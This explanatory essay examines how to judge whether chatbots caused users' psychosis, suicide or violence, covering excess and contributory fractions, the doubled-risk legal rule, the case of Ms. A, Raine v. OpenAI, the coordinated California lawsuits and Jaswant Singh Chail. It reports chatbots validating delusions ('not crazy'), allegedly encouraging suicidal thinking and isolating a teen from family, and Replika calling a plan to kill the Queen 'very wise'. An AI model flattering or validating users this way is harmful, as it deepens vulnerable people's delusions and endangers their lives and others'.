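Suppose a perfect trial shows that a chatbot raises the yearly risk of becoming delusional from 15 to 20 per 1,000 users. One of the 20 users who became delusional asks whether the chatbot made him ill. The trial shows that there were five more cases than there would otherwise have been, but it can't show whether his was one of them.

As Höfler explains, a single case seldom offers an objective way to tell what caused it. One exception is a bullet in a dead body, which an expert can match to a gun. Even then, the victim could have died of heart failure just as the gun went off, though an autopsy can check this. An investigator can likewise use a chat log to match a phrase in a man's delusion to something ChatGPT wrote, but no comparable test can show whether he would have become delusional anyway.

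### Extra cases and earlier cases

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished two kinds of case that an exposure can be responsible for, as Gatto and Campbell explain. Without the exposure, an *excess case* would not have occurred by the end of the study, and a *contributory case* (their word is "etiologic") would not have occurred when it did. Every excess case is therefore also contributory. In the remaining contributory cases, the exposure made people ill earlier, but they would have fallen ill later in the study anyway.

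In the trial above, 1,000 people use the chatbot and 20 become delusional, when 15 would have done so without it. The excess fraction is

(20 − 15) / 20 = 25%.

The contributory fraction depends on what the chatbot did to the other 15 people.

| Effect on the other 15 | Excess cases | Cases brought forward | Contributory fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| Six fall ill earlier | 5 | 6 | 55% |
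| All fall ill earlier | 5 | 15 | 100% |

A study that counts cases at the end of the year finds the same 20 cases in each row. Knowing when people fell ill can narrow the range. Suppose 14 users had become delusional by the end of June, and only 6 would have without the chatbot. That means at least 8 people fell ill earlier than they otherwise would have, so the contributory fraction is at least 8/20, or 40%. It could still be 100%, because a delusion that starts one day early hardly changes a monthly count.

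The excess fraction of 25% is also a minimum. If the chatbot prevented delusions in three other people, only 12 of the 20 would have become delusional without it, and the remaining 8 (40%) are excess cases.

The gap between the two fractions is probably wider for amplification than for creation. In the sufficient-cause model, some people have two complete sets of causes, one that includes the exposure and one that doesn't, and either would make them ill. In Gatto and Campbell's example, every cause except the exposure is present in 40% of people. If the exposure needs one of these causes and the other set consists of two different ones, 6.4% of exposed people have both sets (0.4³). If the other set instead consists of that same cause and a second one, 16% do (0.4²). A vulnerability to psychosis could well belong to both sets, since a vulnerable user might break down after a bereavement even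 without a chatbot. A study of vulnerable people could therefore miss many cases that a chatbot made happen sooner.

### The doubled-risk rule

A plaintiff in a civil suit normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some American courts have turned this into a statistical threshold. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law required families suing over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, to show that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

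The rule comes from a formula. If RR is the risk ratio, the excess fraction is

(RR − 1) / RR,

which exceeds 50% only when RR is above 2. In the chatbot trial, RR is 20/15, or 1.33, so the man who became delusional would lose his case with a probability of 25%. Yet if the chatbot hastened the illness of everyone who would have fallen ill anyway, it certainly contributed to his. The rule treats the excess fraction as the *probability of causation*, meaning the chance that the exposure played a part in a given case. For a case picked at random from the 20, the excess fraction is only the lowest value this probability can have.

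The result also depends on which group the plaintiff belongs to. Suppose that 8 of the 20 cases were among users who slept badly, and only 3 of these would have occurred without the chatbot. The other 12 were among good sleepers and would all have occurred anyway. The excess fraction is then 5/8, or 62.5%, for bad sleepers and zero for good ones. A plaintiff who slept badly would win, but only if the trial had recorded sleep.

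Confounding can make the rule too generous. In the invented cohort study of paranoia, heavy users had 3.6 times the risk of other people, but only 1.5 times the risk of people with the same disposition. A court would calculate a probability of 72% from the first ratio and 33% from the second. No study has reliably measured how much real chatbots change the risk of psychosis or suicide, so a court that required proof of a doubled risk would have to reject every claim, even from people a chatbot had harmed.

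### The case of Ms. A

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction consider the timing, the dose, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the drug. Stopping and restarting are especially informative because doctors can compare the same patient on and off the drug. The same steps can help assess whether a chatbot caused a patient's psychosis.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had a history of major depression, an anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it mundane questions, but she also tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier,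 had left behind an AI version of himself.

She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother. It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

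**Timing.** Ms. A's delusion appeared hours after the chats, so the chatbot could have caused it. But she had already gone a long time without sleep before the chats. She also raised the subject herself, asking about an AI brother she was "supposed to find". If that phrase was already a symptom, her illness began before the chatbot encouraged it.

**Dose.** Her conviction grew during a night of intensive use, which would fit with more chatting doing more harm. But the longer she chatted that night, the longer she went without sleep, so sleep loss could also explain the change.

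**Stopping.** Her delusions disappeared in hospital, and she went home after seven days. By then, her doctors had also given her antipsychotics and sleep medication, withheld the stimulant and tapered the antidepressant. Any of these changes could have helped.

Three months later, after she had started using the chatbot again, she relapsed. If that had been the only change, the relapse would be strong evidence that the chatbot contributed, but several other things had changed too.

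| | First episode | Treatment in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive chatbot use | Yes | Interrupted | Yes |
| Stimulant | Yes | Withheld | Yes |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Tapered | Yes |
| Lost sleep | Yes | Treated | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |

Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic after she left hospital, and that alone could explain the relapse. She was also now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues judge that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. This suggests that she could become psychotic without a sycophantic chatbot, at least after a first episode, but it doesn't show that the first episode would have happened without one, because a person who has been psychotic once is more likely to become so again.

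**Other causes.** Stimulants and lost sleep can each contribute to psychosis or mania. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and Ms. A's doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. She said she had long been prone to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

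Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her delusions, rather than merely being their object. This is convincing about the delusions' content, since the chatbot supplied some of the details and encouraged the central belief. But nobody can establish whether she would still have become psychotic without the chatbot, either that night about something else or a few weeks later.

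If she had previously worked 30 sleepless shifts on the same medication without becoming psychotic, the chatbot would seem a more likely cause, because it was new. But even 30 uneventful nights are compatible with a nearly 10% risk of psychosis per night.

Other cases are easier to judge in part. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to a substance. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it could have worsened or prolonged an episode that it didn't start. The 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas began using a chatbot heavily only after his diagnosis. That heavy use can't have caused the onset, but it might help explain why his symptoms didn't improve more with treatment. Missed doses of his medication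 could also explain this.

### What the law asks

Courts have to decide cases that doctors may leave open. Under the basic legal test, *but-for cause*, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test applies the counterfactual Y(0) to one person, and, as in research, the answer depends on how one describes the harm. The description of a death has to include its time, because everyone dies eventually. Someone who hastens a death can therefore be a but-for cause of it, so the test can cover contributory cases as well as excess ones.

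The but-for test gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause. California courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the state's Supreme Court held in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) that negligence cases should use this test. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

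Under a further rule, defendants must *take the victim as they find him*. If a careless driver bumps into a man with brittle bones and breaks his leg, the driver can't reduce the damages by pointing out that a healthier man would only have been bruised. The rule covers harm the defendant caused, but not harm the victim already had. The table applies this to three hypothetical users, assuming the company is legally at fault and its chatbot was a substantial factor.

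| Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | What the company owes damages for |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable but well | Delusional for six months | All six months |
| Delusional for three months | Delusional for seven months | The four extra months |
| Suicidal thoughts, but survives | Dies by suicide | The death |

All three are cases of amplification, and in the first and third the company is liable for the whole episode or death. The second user can recover damages only for the added harm, because he would have been ill for three months anyway. A jury may divide responsibility among several people or companies at fault, as one did with Meta and YouTube in Kaley's case. But it doesn't assign a percentage to a vulnerability to psychosis, because a vulnerability is not a fault.

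Evidence of other causes can still influence a jury. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of teenagers suing social media companies. Violence at home might fully explain a teenager's depression, or it might have made the teenager more vulnerable to harm from social media. In the second case, the company could not use that vulnerability as a defense.

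### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. According to their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times.

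The chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as the user did, but that ratio doesn't measure its influence on him. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. To judge the chatbot's influence, one would have to know which mentions encouraged him and how he responded.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) sets out its main points:

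- Adam told the chatbot that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he ever used it.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault with everyone else. He objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had broken the terms of use, saying that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Another of the family's lawyers told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and that it had encouraged him on the night he died.

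If Adam did have suicidal thoughts for years, ChatGPT probably didn't create his disposition. But it could still have amplified or accelerated it, since he had lived with those thoughts all that time, and most people who have them don't die by suicide. His account also isn't a true baseline, because he gave it after he had started using ChatGPT.

The 100 referrals matter more for whether OpenAI acted responsibly than for whether ChatGPT contributed to the death, because a chatbot could recommend help in one message and undermine that recommendation in the next. If people did ignore his requests for help, that could be another cause of his death, but it could also have made him more dependent on the chatbot.

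Each side accuses the other of reading Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI said the complaint used "selective portions" of them, and it submitted transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Even the full transcripts can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

### The coordinated California lawsuits

*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of lawsuits that a single judge in San Francisco is handling together. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also covers the suit by Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions.

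The number of suits has grown quickly. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen cases by July and said the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation against OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33. No trial date or ruling on causation had been reported by then, so we can't tell from the growing number of suits how many of the claims are true.

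One dispute is over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. Under strict liability, families would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, only that ChatGPT was defective and the defect caused the harm. They would have to prove causation either way.

The plaintiffs make different claims about the users' earlier mental health. The man with bipolar disorder whose suit Law360 describes alleges amplification outright. The family of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old with no known mental health problems, makes a claim closer to creation. They allege that ChatGPT began to raise dark existential ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek term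 for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

A word count can't establish who introduced the ideas or what effect they had. But Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. If his early conversations survive, they could provide a dated record of how he wrote before the philosophical conversations began, which most cases lack. If he never mentioned despair in two years of chats, the claim that ChatGPT created his despair would be stronger, although he might have felt it earlier and not mentioned it to a tool he used for homework.

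### When Jaswant Singh Chail formed his intention

Violent extremism also raises a question of timing, because a person can hold an extreme idea for years before deciding to act on it. Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai on the companion app Replika. About a week before the break-in, he told Sarai that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot replied "That's very wise", according to Fortune (2023).

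Chail pleaded guilty, but before sentencing him the judge had to determine his mental state in the months before the offence. In his *Sentencing Remarks*, Mr Justice Hilliard (2023) said that the psychiatric evidence conflicted on several topics. The Journal (2023) reports his finding that Chail had harboured homicidal thoughts and acted on them "before he became psychotic". LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* also reports that he concluded Chail's mental health problems began only after he had started planning the attack. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure psychiatric hospital, and a further five on extended licence.

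This finding makes it unlikely that Sarai made Chail psychotic and the psychosis then gave him the idea. It doesn't establish whether he had the idea before he began using the app, because the court compared when he formed the plan with when he became ill, not with when he first used the app. In his journal, he described his target as representing people who had "desecrated" his homeland, which suggests a motive from outside the chats. But he also believed the attack would reunite him with Sarai in death, a motive he could not have had without the chatbot.

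According to Gizmodo, prosecutors said that Chail had not decided to act on his thoughts until he shared them with Sarai. If so, the chatbot may have amplified an existing idea by turning it into a decision. But he may have told Sarai because he was already close to deciding. A journal entry or other evidence of planning from before he installed Replika could show that the idea came first, but not whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's approval.
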